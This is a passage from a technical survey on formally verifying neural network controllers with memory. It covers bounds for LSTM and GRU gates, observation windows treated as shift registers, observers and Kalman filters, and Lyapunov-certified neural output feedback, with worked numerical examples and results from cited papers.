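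An RNN model of the plant makes more sense when the engineer has recordings of the plant but no equations for it. To establish a worst-case e_t from those recordings, the engineer also has to assume something about the plant between the recorded points, such as a limit on how sharply its response can change.

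## Bounding LSTM and GRU cells

Both recurrent policies in the earlier comparison of deployed controllers, for the robot hand and the ten quadrotors, use gates. Most of the methods described so far rely on ReLUs, whose graphs consist of straight lines. Gates use smooth curves and multiply variables together, so a verifier has to enclose each product between simpler functions. Researchers have done this for LSTM classifiers since 2019, but unlike a classifier's inputs, a controller's observations depend on its earlier outputs.

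### The LSTM and GRU equations

An LSTM carries two lists of numbers from one step to the next, the hidden state h and the cell state c. Its gates use the sigmoid function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Given an observation o, one step computes:

- forget gate: f = σ(W_f h + V_f o + b_f)
- input gate: i = σ(W_i h + V_i o + b_i)
- candidate: g = tanh(W_g h + V_g o + b_g)
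- output gate: q = σ(W_q h + V_q o + b_q)
- new cell state: c′ = f × c + i × g
- new hidden state: h′ = q × tanh(c′)

Here × multiplies two lists entry by entry. The forget gate sets the fraction of the old cell state that each unit keeps, and the input gate sets the fraction of the candidate that the unit adds. An LSTM with 32 units carries 64 numbers, so the joint state is larger than with a plain RNN of the same width.

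A GRU carries only h. In a common version, one step computes:

- update gate: z = σ(W_z h + V_z o + b_z)
- reset gate: r = σ(W_r h + V_r o + b_r)
- candidate: g = tanh(W_g (r × h) + V_g o + b_g)
- new hidden state: h′ = z × h + (1 − z) × g

Some software applies the reset gate after multiplying by W_g, which gives a different function, so the verifier must use the same version as the controller.

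Sigmoid and tanh each take one input, and simple formulas give straight lines that bound them above and below. Products such as σ(a) × tanh(b) take two inputs, and their graphs are curved surfaces that no finite set of linear pieces can reproduce exactly. The MILP, star-set and hybrid-zonotope methods therefore lose their exactness on gated networks.

### How large the memory can grow

If the inputs to all of an LSTM unit's gates lie between −1 and 1, the input and forget gates are each at most σ(1) = 0.731, and the candidate is at most tanh(1) = 0.762 in size. Each step therefore adds at most 0.731 × 0.762 = 0.557 to the size of the cell state. If the cell state starts at zero, its size is at most 0.557 after one step, 0.731 × 0.557 + 0.557 = 0.964 after two, and 1.262 after three. It never exceeds 0.557/(1 − 0.731), which is about 2.07.

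If the forget gate's input can reach 3, the gate can reach 0.953, and the cell's limit rises to about 11.7. In general, the limit is 0.557 × (1 + e^a), where a is the largest input to the forget gate, so a slightly looser bound on that input can greatly loosen the bound on the cell. The hidden state's limit rises much less, because tanh is almost flat for large inputs. With the output gate at most 0.731, raising the cell's limit from 2.07 to 11.7 raises the hidden state's limit only from 0.708 to 0.731.

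These limits hold for any number of steps, provided the gate inputs stay in range. An LSTM's hidden state always lies between −1 and 1 after the first step, so if the observations are also bounded, an engineer can guarantee some range for the gate inputs in advance. The resulting box can be very large. If the forget gate's input can reach 4 and the other gates are unrestricted, the box has to allow cell states up to about 55 in magnitude. It then includes cell states that no real run produces, from which a unit's output stays near its maximum for several steps while the cell state decays.

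A GRU's hidden state fits in a smaller box because each new state is a weighted average of the old state h and the candidate g, with weights z and 1 − z. A hidden state that starts between −1 and 1 therefore always stays there. Interval arithmetic can still give a bound above 1. If z is between 0.269 and 0.731, h is at most 1 and g is at most 0.762, it bounds z × h by 0.731 and (1 − z) × g by 0.557, for a total of 1.288. The true maximum is 0.936, because z and 1 − z cannot both be 0.731.

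### Planes above and below a product

To avoid such losses, a verifier can bound each product by planes. Over the box of values that a and b can take, it looks for coefficients that satisfy

A a + B b + C ≤ σ(a) × tanh(b) ≤ A′ a + B′ b + C′.

The planes keep part of the relation between the product and its inputs, and the verifier can substitute them into the next equation. Flat planes at the product's lowest and highest values would also be sound but would discard that relation.

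Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain why the best planes have no closed formula. Finding one amounts to solving for six unknowns at once, among them the three coefficients and the point where the plane touches the surface. In their worked example, the output gate's input a lies between 0.4 and 1.6, and the cell's equations put c between about 0.23 and 0.77. The plane 0.04a + 0.46c + 0.01 lies below σ(a) × tanh(c) throughout that box. At a = 1 and c = 0.5, for instance, the plane is at 0.28 and the product is 0.34. (The paper prints −0.79 to 0.62 as the range of c. The plane would not be a lower bound there, so the printed range is probably a slip.)

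Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, found the planes by gradient descent, running a separate optimisation for each product. They derived bounds for plain RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs, but their experiments did not include GRUs. The optimisation is slow, and Ryou and colleagues object that it isn't guaranteed to find the best plane.

Cert-RNN (2021) used zonotopes instead. *RNN-Guard* (2023) defines a zonotope by a centre and continuous generators. Hybrid zonotopes also have binary generators and equations. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), Cert-RNN encloses the permitted inputs in a zonotope, passes it through a plain RNN or an LSTM, and gets tighter bounds than boxes give because the zonotope preserves correlations between variables. For example, suppose a gate multiplies σ(a) by tanh(b), where a lies between −1 and 1 and b is always −a. The product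 never exceeds about 0.21, but a box treats a and b as independent and allows values up to 0.557.

Ryou and colleagues' verifier, Prover, replaces gradient descent with a calculation in two stages:

1. It samples 100 points in the box and solves a small linear program for the plane that stays below the product at those points and as close to it as possible.
2. The plane may still rise above the product between the sampled points. The largest violation must occur at a corner of the box or where a derivative is zero, and the second condition reduces to equations with a few solutions. Prover checks them all and shifts the plane down by the largest violation, which makes the bound sound.

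The plane closest to one product is not always the best for proving the final property. Prover therefore computes five planes for each bound, one from samples of the whole box and four from samples of triangles within it, then uses gradient descent to find the weighted average that gives the tightest bound on the network's output. The average is sound because all five planes are. In the worked example, one output of the cell has to exceed another, and the true difference is always at least about 0.10. The closest planes prove only a lower bound of −0.11 on this difference, while the learned averages raise the bound to 0.01, which completes the proof.

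### What the early verifiers certified

POPQORN, Cert-RNN and Prover all certify classifiers in open loop. As in the speaker-recognition tests, the network must keep its answer when the numbers in a given sequence change slightly. Ko and colleagues cut images of handwritten digits into strips, fed the strips to an LSTM one at a time, and searched for the largest change they could certify. They compared it with the smallest change that an attack needed to alter the class. The true limit lies between the two. For an LSTM with 32 units, the averages were:

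| Steps | Certified change per pixel | Change found by attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 |

The gap grows from a factor of about 13 to about 32. Since the attacks did not get easier on longer sequences, the certified values probably fall because the bounds get looser, not because the networks become more fragile. On a server with 16 Tesla K80 GPUs, 1,000 images took about four hours with four steps and a day with 14.

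Ryou and colleagues compared Prover with POPQORN on ten images, using an LSTM with 32 units and seven steps and changing only the first strip. POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image. Prover took 65 seconds with single planes and 348 with learned averages, and both versions certified larger changes. They then allowed every pixel in every strip to change by 0.01 and tried to certify 100 images per network:

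| Steps | LSTM layers and units | Certified, single planes | Certified, learned averages | Seconds, learned averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 × 32 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 |
| 4 | 2 × 32 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 |
| 4 | 3 × 32 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 |
| 4 | 1 × 128 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 |
| 7 | 1 × 32 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 |

Adding three steps hurt the results far more than quadrupling the number of units. This suggests that a long horizon will be a greater obstacle to verifying a controller than a wide network. A policy that runs 100 times a second completes seven steps in only 0.07 seconds.

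Prover also handled larger networks when the permitted changes were small. On recordings of single spoken words, an LSTM with two layers of 50 units kept its answer for 75% of the inputs when the added noise was 110 decibels quieter than the signal, and for 46% when it was 100 decibels quieter. The largest network had four layers of 256 units and recognised six human activities from accelerations and rotation rates. A drone's inertial sensor supplies the same kinds of measurement, but this network only labelled the motion and did not influence it.

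### Backward bounds and splitting

*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) starts from POPQORN's bounds and splits cases only when those bounds fail. Its main tests use plain RNN classifiers with ReLU or tanh units, and a smaller set uses LSTMs.

The method first moves forward through the sequence to find a range for the input of every unit at every step. It then computes an upper bound on an output by working backwards:

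1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden state's units.
2. It replaces each unit by a straight line in that unit's input, using the upper line if the unit's weight is positive and the lower line if the weight is negative.
3. It substitutes the formula for those inputs, which contains the previous hidden state and the latest observation.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until only the observations and the initial hidden state remain.

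The result is a linear function of the input sequence, and its maximum is easy to compute. If the function is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.3 and both inputs lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the output is at most 0.6. Backward bounds are usually tighter than interval arithmetic because effects of the same observation that arrive through different units can cancel before the method uses the observation's range. Lower bounds work the same way with the upper and lower lines exchanged. The network's classification stays the same if the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bounds for all the others.

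Most of the error comes from units whose input can be negative or positive. In Lin and Hong's example, which uses invented numbers, a ReLU at the first step has an input between −0.04 and 0.09. The straight-line bounds can miss its true output by up to 0.028, and the recurrent weights carry the error into every later step. The correct class has a lower bound of 0.18 and its rival an upper bound of 0.21, so the proof fails. Splitting the ReLU's input range at zero makes its bounds exact in both cases. The class bounds become 0.23 against 0.19 in one case and 0.27 against 0.17 in the other, so this one split is enough to prove the property.

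Lin and Hong choose which units to split by scoring each unit's importance with a gradient-based form of SHAP, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to its output. They keep the five highest-scoring units whose inputs can have either sign, and split those from earlier steps first because an early split tightens all the later bounds. Five levels of splitting need at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 splits. A poor score can lead to an unhelpful split, but it can't produce a false proof because the method has to certify every case.

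For LSTMs, the method splits at the point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines, because splitting a sigmoid or tanh at zero does not make its bounds exact. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, also choose where to split curved functions, but calculate good points in advance and store them in a lookup table. Their method is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition in 2023 and 2024.

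Lin and Hong tested 50 inputs per network. They raised the permitted change in increments of 0.001 until bound propagation failed, then tried splitting at that value. On images presented as eight-step sequences, splitting rescued 24 of 43 failures for a 16-unit ReLU network and 35 of 50 for the tanh version. With 64 units and 32 steps, it rescued 12 and 4 of 50. The LSTM results on handwritten digits were:

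| Steps | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

Lin and Hong report that the number of rescued inputs peaks at two steps and at medium widths. These counts depend partly on how many inputs failed in the first place. With 32 units, the share of failed inputs that are rescued falls steadily from 88% at one step to 16% at seven.

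A rescue guarantees an increase of only 0.001 in the certified change, and the test does not measure how much further splitting could extend it. Splitting took longer than bound propagation alone in every configuration. The extra time was greater for tanh networks than for ReLU networks, because the method must compute new lines in every case.

### Why a certificate for one sequence does not cover a loop

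A certificate for a classifier applies to all input sequences close to a given one. To use it in a control loop, the verifier would first have to prove that the observations stay close to that sequence, and whether they do depends on the plant.

Proving that a policy's choice won't change does not prove that the choice is safe. Suppose a policy can push left, push right or do nothing, and a certificate proves that it does nothing as long as every observation so far lies within 0.1 of zero. Let the plant's next position be x′ = 2x + u, where u is the push, and suppose the sensor is exact and the plant starts at 0.05. The policy does nothing, as certified, and the position moves to 0.1 and then 0.2, so the third observation is outside the certified range. The certificate is correct, but doing nothing was the wrong action.

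With the plant x′ = x/2 + u, the same certificate does lead to a closed-loop proof. If the position is within 0.1 of zero and the policy outputs u = 0, the next position is within 0.05, so the next observation is also in range. The argument then repeats for as many steps as the certificate covers. This argument needs a certificate for the action at every step, but the classifiers in these tests produce only one output, at the end of the sequence.

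Real control loops also start from many states, and the resulting trajectories usually differ by much more than the small changes certified above. An engineer could cover the starting set with many certificates around different sequences, but each certificate would need its own argument that the plant stays in range. Together, these arguments would amount to a closed-loop reachability analysis.

### Limits on sensitivity

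If a network has Lipschitz constant L, changing any input sequence by a distance d changes the output by at most L × d. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, compute such a constant for plain RNNs over a fixed number of steps. They treat the initial hidden state as part of the input, so the bound also covers errors in that state.

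Their method unrolls the network and uses the fact that tanh never slopes downwards and never has a slope above 1. If a unit's input changes by Δv and its output by Δy, this means that

Δy × (Δy − Δv) ≤ 0.

The method combines these inequalities for all units and steps, each with its own positive weight. It then uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, to find the smallest L it can prove from them. Each solution covers only the output at the last step, so guaranteeing a whole sequence requires a separate solution for each length up to the horizon.

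Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested 100 tanh networks trained to predict the water levels in three connected tanks from the inflows. For a single step, the certified constant was less than 1% above the greatest sensitivity that a gradient-based search could find. For long sequences of up to 100 steps, it was about 30% above. Random sampling with ten million pairs of inputs found much lower sensitivities on long sequences, so testing can be very misleading. Restricting the inputs to a known range improved the certified constant by only 1.1% on average. The paper doesn't give the networks' hidden size or the computing time, so the method's practical limits are unclear.

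The tank networks were easier to analyse than the gated classifiers, which helps explain why their small loss over 100 steps looks much better than the classifiers' results. Their training continued until the recurrent weights could no longer amplify differences in the hidden state, so early disturbances faded. The distance d also combines the changes at all steps. If one input changes by 0.01 at each of 100 steps, d is 0.01 × √100 = 0.1, and the output of a network with L = 2 can change by up to 0.2.

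The tank networks model a plant and do not control it. Even for a policy, a Lipschitz constant would limit only how much its actions change. An engineer would still have to account for how the plant turns those changes into new observations, as some stability certificates do.

### Gated controllers in closed loop

A brief search, mainly of work from 2025 and 2026, found no LSTM or GRU controllers verified in closed loop. The nearest result is the hybrid-zonotope analysis by Zhang and Xu, which handles plain ReLU networks. They expect it to extend to other activation functions through approximate sets. Gated networks would also need such sets for their multiplications, which take two inputs each.

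Recent closed-loop tools can handle smooth functions, but the published methods assume a memoryless policy. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) combines plant and policy into one function of the plant's current state, computes bounds on the next state, and repeats this from those bounds. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between bounding the policy with CROWN and bounding the states of a continuous-time plant with Taylor models, which are polynomials with guaranteed error bounds. Its policy also depends only on the current state and known inputs such as a reference trajectory.

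In principle, the first of these methods needs only a larger state. The function would take the plant's state, h and c, and return the next values of all three. For a pendulum with a 32-unit LSTM policy, it would have 66 inputs, 2 for the pendulum's state and 32 each for h and c. The method relies on the bound-propagation tool auto_LiRPA, which already handled an LSTM and a GRU in the *StarV* experiment, though only in open loop and over two steps.

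Keeping the bounds tight is difficult. Bounding each of the 66 numbers separately would lose the relation between plant and memory, as with plain RNNs, and the gate products would add further error. Bounding several steps at once would help, but the backward calculation would have to pass through every gate product in those steps, as well as the plant's equations.

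## Observation windows and state estimators

Five of the eight deployed controllers compared earlier keep their memory mainly in an observation window or a state estimator. The policy network then has no hidden state, but a verifier still has to add the stored readings or the estimate to the plant's state.

### The window as a shift register

The toy loop in the first section has a window of two observations. Its policy u = h − o is a fixed function of those observations, so the same pair always gives the same action. In the loop, however, the policy can move the plant in either direction from position 1, depending on the previous observation.

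A shift register describes such a window. It is a row of storage slots in which every entry moves one place along at each step, the newest observation enters at the front and the oldest drops out. For a linear plant and a policy f that reads three observations, the loop is:

- plant: x′ = Ax + Bu
- register: w₁′ = Cx and w₂′ = w₁
- policy: u = f(Cx, w₁, w₂)

If the plant has n state variables and the policy reads k observations of m numbers each, the joint state has n + (k − 1)m numbers, because the current observation comes directly from the plant. For a pendulum with two state variables and a policy that reads four angles, the joint state has 2 + 3 = 5 numbers. If the window also holds the last j actions, each with p numbers, they add jp more.

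Several closed-loop tools could accept systems in this form. Everett and colleagues assume a linear plant and a feedforward policy that receives a linear function of the state plus bounded noise. Copying a reading is a linear operation, so the register only adds rows to the plant's matrices. *Closing the Loop* covers nonlinear plants but defines the policy on the full state, so the policy would need zero weights on the variables its sensors do not measure. The register can serve as the hidden state in the recursive MILP of Hosseini and colleagues if the plant and sensors are piecewise linear.

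How much computation the extra dimensions add depends on the method. They add little to a MILP over several steps, because the register contains no ReLUs and each stored reading equals a variable that the program already has for an earlier step. They add far more to methods that divide the state space into boxes. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), which attaches a learned model of the camera images to the policy, splits the state space into rectangular cells and finds the possible actions in each. With 20 cells per dimension, the pendulum alone has 400 cells, and three stored angles raise the number to 3.2 million.

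Kumar and colleagues' walking robot has an observation window of 2,100 numbers, which no such grid can cover. The window is also nearly eight times the size of the 270-state system that Everett and colleagues use to show that their method handles many dimensions.

### Inferring speed from two readings

A verifier also has to preserve the relation between successive readings. Suppose a cart's position stays between −0.1 and 0.1 m, its speed never exceeds 0.1 m/s, and a sensor reads the position every 0.1 seconds. The policy estimates the velocity as (p − w)/0.1, where p is the current reading and w is the previous one. The cart moves at most 0.01 m between readings, so this estimate always lies between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s.

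A verifier that stores a separate range for each reading allows p = 0.1 together with w = −0.1. The inferred speed is then 0.2/0.1 = 2 m/s, so its range becomes −2 to 2, which is twenty times too wide. About 90% of the pairs (p, w) in this box can never occur. If the policy brakes with a force equal to twice the inferred speed, the verifier allows forces of up to 4 instead of 0.2, which loosens the bounds on the next position and speed.

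Faster sampling makes the problem worse. If a policy runs 100 times a second, its readings are 0.01 seconds apart, and the inferred speed would range from −20 to 20 m/s, which is two hundred times too wide.

Replacing w with the difference d = p − w in the joint state fixes this example. A box with p between −0.1 and 0.1 and d between −0.01 and 0.01 then describes the possible pairs almost exactly. The method of Everett and colleagues bounds the reachable set in directions the user chooses, so adding p − w as a direction has the same effect. Star sets and hybrid zonotopes also keep the relation between p and w, as long as the register and the plant share variables.

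### Noise that stays in the window

If each reading in the cart example can be wrong by up to 0.001 m, the inferred speed can be wrong by 0.002/0.1 = 0.02 m/s, a fifth of the cart's top speed. The policy uses each reading twice, so an error that raises the inferred speed at one step lowers it by the same amount at the next.

The shared errors limit how far the loop can drift. Multiplying each inferred speed by 0.1 seconds and adding the results over 50 steps gives the cart's displacement with an error of at most 0.002 m, because all the reading errors except the first and last cancel. A verifier that draws new errors for every window allows an error of 50 × 0.002 = 0.1 m. Its result is still sound but may be too loose to prove the property.

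Everett and colleagues model the plant's disturbances and the sensor noise as separate draws at each step. With the register described above, the reading that the policy sees and the copy that the register stores would therefore have unrelated noise. An engineer can avoid this by also storing the current reading and having the policy read everything from the register. Each error then enters the loop only once, when the sensor takes the reading. The joint state grows to n + km numbers.

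### Filling the window at start-up

When a controller switches on, it has no earlier readings, so the software has to fill the register with placeholder values. If it uses zeros and the cart is at rest at 0.1 m, the inferred speed is 1 m/s, ten times the cart's maximum, and the policy brakes even though the cart is not moving. If it copies the first reading into every slot, the inferred speed is 0. The verifier has to use the same rule as the deployed software, because the two rules produce different sets of initial joint states.

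An observation window has an advantage over a hidden state because its initial contents leave the register after k − 1 steps, although their effect on the plant may last longer. A recurrent network can carry traces of its initial memory indefinitely. The sensor's range also bounds every reading in the window, so there is always a crude box that contains the memory. A ReLU hidden state may have no such bound.

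This forgetting makes windows well suited to k-induction, a way of proving that a property holds forever. Ordinary induction shows that one safe step leads to another. In k-induction, the verifier checks the first few steps from the actual start, then assumes that several successive steps are safe and proves that the next one is too. If the assumed steps cover at least the length of the window, every reading in the register comes from those steps, so the engineer doesn't need a separate invariant for the register. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applied k-induction to two learned controllers for communication networks, the congestion controller Aurora and the video streamer Pensieve, on a six-core desktop computer.

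### Convolutions and transformers over the window

A temporal convolution applies the same small filter at successive positions along the window. Each application is a weighted sum, usually followed by a ReLU, so a verifier can encode the layer as an ordinary feedforward layer with repeated weights.

Consecutive windows share most of their readings, so an analysis that covers several steps can reuse much of its work. For example, a window of 50 readings has 46 positions for a filter that spans five readings and moves one reading at a time. With 32 such filters, there are 46 × 32 = 1,472 ReLUs per control step. At the next step, 45 of the 46 groups of five readings are the same as before, so only 32 ReLUs are new. A MILP for the whole loop can reuse the other 1,440, but a tool that analyses each step separately has to bound them again.

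Transformers are harder to verify. Their attention mechanism multiplies learned features of the readings together, turns the results into weights with an exponential function, and uses the weights to average other features. The products and exponentials rule out an exact MILP, as the gates of an LSTM do. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so each output lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers it averages, which gives a simple bound. Interval arithmetic that ignores the sum of the weights gives a looser bound, as it does for a GRU's update gate.

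### Adding a fixed-gain observer

An observer is a state estimator that runs a copy of the plant's model and corrects it with each measurement. In the simplest version, a fixed matrix L, called the gain, sets the size of the correction. With a linear plant and a neural policy π, the loop is:

- plant: x′ = Ax + Bu
- observer: x̂′ = Ax̂ + Bu + L(Cx − Cx̂)
- policy: u = π(x̂)

The joint state (x, x̂) has 2n numbers. It fits the form that Everett and colleagues accept because the policy's input, x̂, is a linear function of the joint state.

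As with the two position readings, it helps to track a difference, here the estimation error e = x̂ − x. The action cancels out, leaving e′ = (A − LC)e. For example, if the plant is x′ = 1.2x + u, with an exact position sensor and a gain of L = 0.7, the error halves at every step under any policy. If we replace the network with the policy u = −0.8x̂, the plant follows x′ = 0.4x − 0.8e, so the position and the error both shrink to zero.

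With a nonlinear plant, the next estimation error depends on the plant's state and the action as well as on the current error, because the observer's model predicts f(x̂, u) while the plant moves to f(x, u).

### Kalman filters and learned estimators

A Kalman filter recalculates its gain at every step from a covariance matrix, which describes the estimate's uncertainty. For a linear plant with known noise statistics and regular measurements, the covariance does not depend on the measured values, so an engineer can calculate all the gains in advance. The loop is then time-varying, which Everett and colleagues allow, though the gain usually settles to a constant.

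An extended Kalman filter handles a nonlinear plant by linearizing it around the current estimate. Its gain then depends on earlier measurements, so the covariance becomes part of the controller's memory. A filter with six state variables, like the one in the racing drone Swift, has 21 distinct covariance entries. Swift's filter receives corrections only when a network detects a gate, so its gain depends on the camera images even if the filter's equations are linear. The verifier would have to track the 21 entries and bound a matrix inversion at each correction.

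Kalman filter theory usually assumes Gaussian noise, which has no maximum, so it can't give a worst-case error. A worst-case proof has to assume bounded noise. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) instead states safety as a probability. It uses the mean and covariance of the estimation error to construct a safety condition on the estimate, and relates the probability that the true state leaves the safe set to the probability that the estimate does.

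Learned estimators have no standard formula for their error. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) considers a neural observer that estimates both the plant's state and an unknown disturbance. A linear matrix inequality (a convex condition on matrices) can certify that such an observer is stable, but the paper describes solving it for high-capacity networks as extremely challenging. If the estimator is a recurrent network, the verifier also has to include its hidden state.

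### Assuming a bound on the estimation error

An engineer can avoid analysing the estimator and the policy together by splitting the proof with a contract. The contract requires the estimator to keep its error within a bound ε, and the policy to keep the plant safe for every sequence of errors within that bound. The verifier then replaces the estimator with x̂ = x + e, where e can take any permitted value at each step, so the state is again only n numbers.

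In the one-dimensional example with an initial error of at most 0.1, the contract is enough to prove that a position starting within about 0.133 of zero stays within that range, because 0.4 × 0.133 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.133. It isn't enough to prove that the position approaches zero, because it allows an error of 0.1 forever. The joint analysis can prove that the position approaches zero because it includes the halving of the error. But the contract's proof remains valid if the engineer installs a different estimator that meets the same bound.

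*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses this approach. The method works backwards in time on a grid of plant states. For each state, it computes how close the worst possible errors could bring the plant to failure before the horizon. The grid values are approximations, so a strict proof would also need a bound on their error.

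In the first test, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering command. Each analysis used a grid with 101 points along each of three state variables and took at most 2 seconds on an NVIDIA 3090 Ti graphics card.

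The error bounds come from test images made in a flight simulator. The aircraft is safe with bounds that cover 99.68% of the observed errors, but not with bounds that cover 99.7%. The policy's part of the contract is therefore proved only up to this limit, and the estimator's part is supported by measurement, not proof. If errors exceeded the bounds in 0.32% of images, a run of 200 images would contain 0.64 such errors on average.

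In the second test, a rover drives among obstacles at 1 m/s and estimates its position from camera images, less accurately in the dark. Lin and colleagues let the bound on the position error grow by 0.1 m for every second since the rover last switched on its headlights. The analysis tracks this elapsed time in place of everything else that the estimator remembers. The policy is a neural network that imitates an optimisation-based controller. Bounding its actions on a grid with 100 points for each of three state variables and for time took about 30 minutes on an NVIDIA 5090, and the safety analysis took another 20 seconds. The analysis also gives the longest time that the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state.

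For the original, optimisation-based controller, 10,000 random simulations from each grid state missed many unsafe starting states that the analysis found. Lin and colleagues also compared their method with the set-based tool NNV on a ReLU policy with two layers of 128 units. NNV's sets of potentially unsafe states were 1.9 to 3.2 times larger, and computing them took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, compared with 27 seconds on a graphics card for the grid method. The grid method scales poorly with the number of dimensions. Adding one stored reading to the joint state would make a grid with 100 points per variable 100 times larger.

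### Proving the error bound without circular reasoning

Whoever designs or certifies the estimator must separately prove the bound on its estimation error. For a linear observer with bounded noise, the error equation is enough to prove it. In the one-dimensional example, sensor errors of up to 0.01 change the equation to e′ = 0.5e + 0.7v, where v is the sensor error, and the estimation error settles within 0.007/0.5 = 0.014.

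Berin-Costain, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers*, prove such a bound for a learned observer. One network maps the plant's state x to new coordinates z in which the observer is a stable linear system driven by the measurements. A second network maps z back to an estimate of x. The long-run error is at most

(S × R)/λ + E.

Here R is the largest amount by which the first network violates the equation that defines the new coordinates, S is the second network's largest sensitivity to its input, λ is the slowest rate at which old errors decay in the observer, and E is the largest error from mapping a state to z and back. The verifier α,β-CROWN bounds R, S and E over a whole region of plant states.

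Berin-Costain and colleagues tested two oscillators, each with two state variables and a sensor that measures one of them. The first networks had seven or eight hidden layers of 100 to 128 units, and the paper reports no computing times. The certified error bounds were 0.181 for the reverse Duffing oscillator and 0.112 for the Van der Pol oscillator. Sensor noise of up to 0.033 raised the Van der Pol bound to 0.685, about a third of the largest position in the region. These bounds apply only after the initial error has died away, but a safety proof also has to cover the first seconds, for which the same analysis gives a looser bound.

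The proof assumes that the plant always stays in the region where α,β-CROWN checked the networks. The two oscillators have no control input and stay there on their own. In a control loop, staying in the region depends on the policy. The policy relies on the estimate, and the estimate's error bound holds only in that region. Each half of the contract therefore depends on the other, and assuming one to prove the other would be circular unless the proof orders them in time.

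Induction over time steps solves this problem. For a region X and an error bound ε, the engineer proves three statements:

- The plant starts in X with an error of at most ε.
- If the plant is in X and the error is at most ε, the plant's next state is in X.
- Under the same conditions, the next error is at most ε.

The last two statements use only facts about the current step to prove facts about the next, so the reasoning is not circular. Suppose the sensor in the one-dimensional example works only at positions between −1 and 1, with errors of up to 0.01. If the position is in that range and the estimation error is at most 0.1, the next position is within 0.4 + 0.08 = 0.48 of zero and the next estimation error is at most 0.05 + 0.007 = 0.057. Both values are within the original bounds, so the bounds also hold at every later step.

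A contract of this kind is an inductive invariant for the joint system, with X and ε chosen separately. A joint analysis can find invariants with other shapes, such as one that allows a large error near the centre of the region but only a small one near the edge. It may therefore succeed when no single ε works.

### Verified loops with neural observers

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, verified the joint system for nonlinear plants, with neural networks as both policy and observer. They knew of no earlier formal guarantee for neural output feedback, which is control that relies on measurements instead of the full state. Their observer is

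x̂′ = f(x̂, u) + φ(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φ(x̂, 0),

where f is the plant model, y the measurement, h(x̂) the measurement that the observer expects, and φ a network that replaces the fixed gain. The last two terms cancel when y matches the expected measurement, so an exact estimate stays exact. The policy receives both x̂ and y.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the goal (the plant in its target state, with zero error) and positive everywhere else. For every joint state (x, e) in a box, the verifier checks that either V is at least a chosen limit ρ, or the next step stays in the box and reduces V by a fixed fraction. The points in the box with V below ρ then form an inductive invariant, and every run that starts from one of them converges to the goal.

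The printed equation for the next error subtracts the current plant state, although the definition of e requires the next state. This is probably a misprint, but anyone implementing the method from the paper would need to correct it.

Yang and colleagues applied the method to a pendulum whose sensor measures only its angle, and to a drone that moves in a vertical plane and measures distances to the ground with a few laser beams. The drone must hold a constant height, and its state consists of height, tilt and their rates of change. The policies have two or three layers of eight units and the observers have two. α,β-CROWN splits the box into smaller regions until its bounds prove the condition in each.

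In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained networks for the same loops to be easier to verify. They minimised the verifier's bounds on violations and split the difficult regions during training. The final verification starts from those regions.

| Loop | Numbers in the joint state | Verification time, Yang and colleagues | Verification time, Shi and colleagues | Regions examined, Shi and colleagues |
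|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 94 seconds | 5.3 seconds | 134,187 |
| Drone, full state known | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 154 million |
| Drone, laser distances | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 2.7 billion |

Verifying the largest loop needed the regions from training, because verification without them had not finished after 12 hours. Including training, Shi and colleagues took 2.8 hours for this loop, compared with 9.0 for the earlier method. For the pendulum, they took longer, 11.9 minutes compared with 8.8. The number of regions rises by a factor of about 20,000 from the pendulum to the drone with lasers. The plants differ too, but splitting boxes in eight dimensions is clearly close to the limit of this approach.

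The certified part of the drone's state space is small. The box allows heights within only 0.1 m of the target and height errors up to 0.05 m. Based on the volumes Shi and colleagues report, the joint states with a guarantee fill about 0.0007% of the box with the earlier method and 0.1% with theirs. The 164-fold gain in volume corresponds to a region about 1.9 times wider in each of the eight dimensions.

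*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) turned the drone with laser distances into a benchmark for other verifiers. Each problem has a time limit of 200 seconds and covers only a random part of the box, so solving one does not prove that the whole loop is stable.

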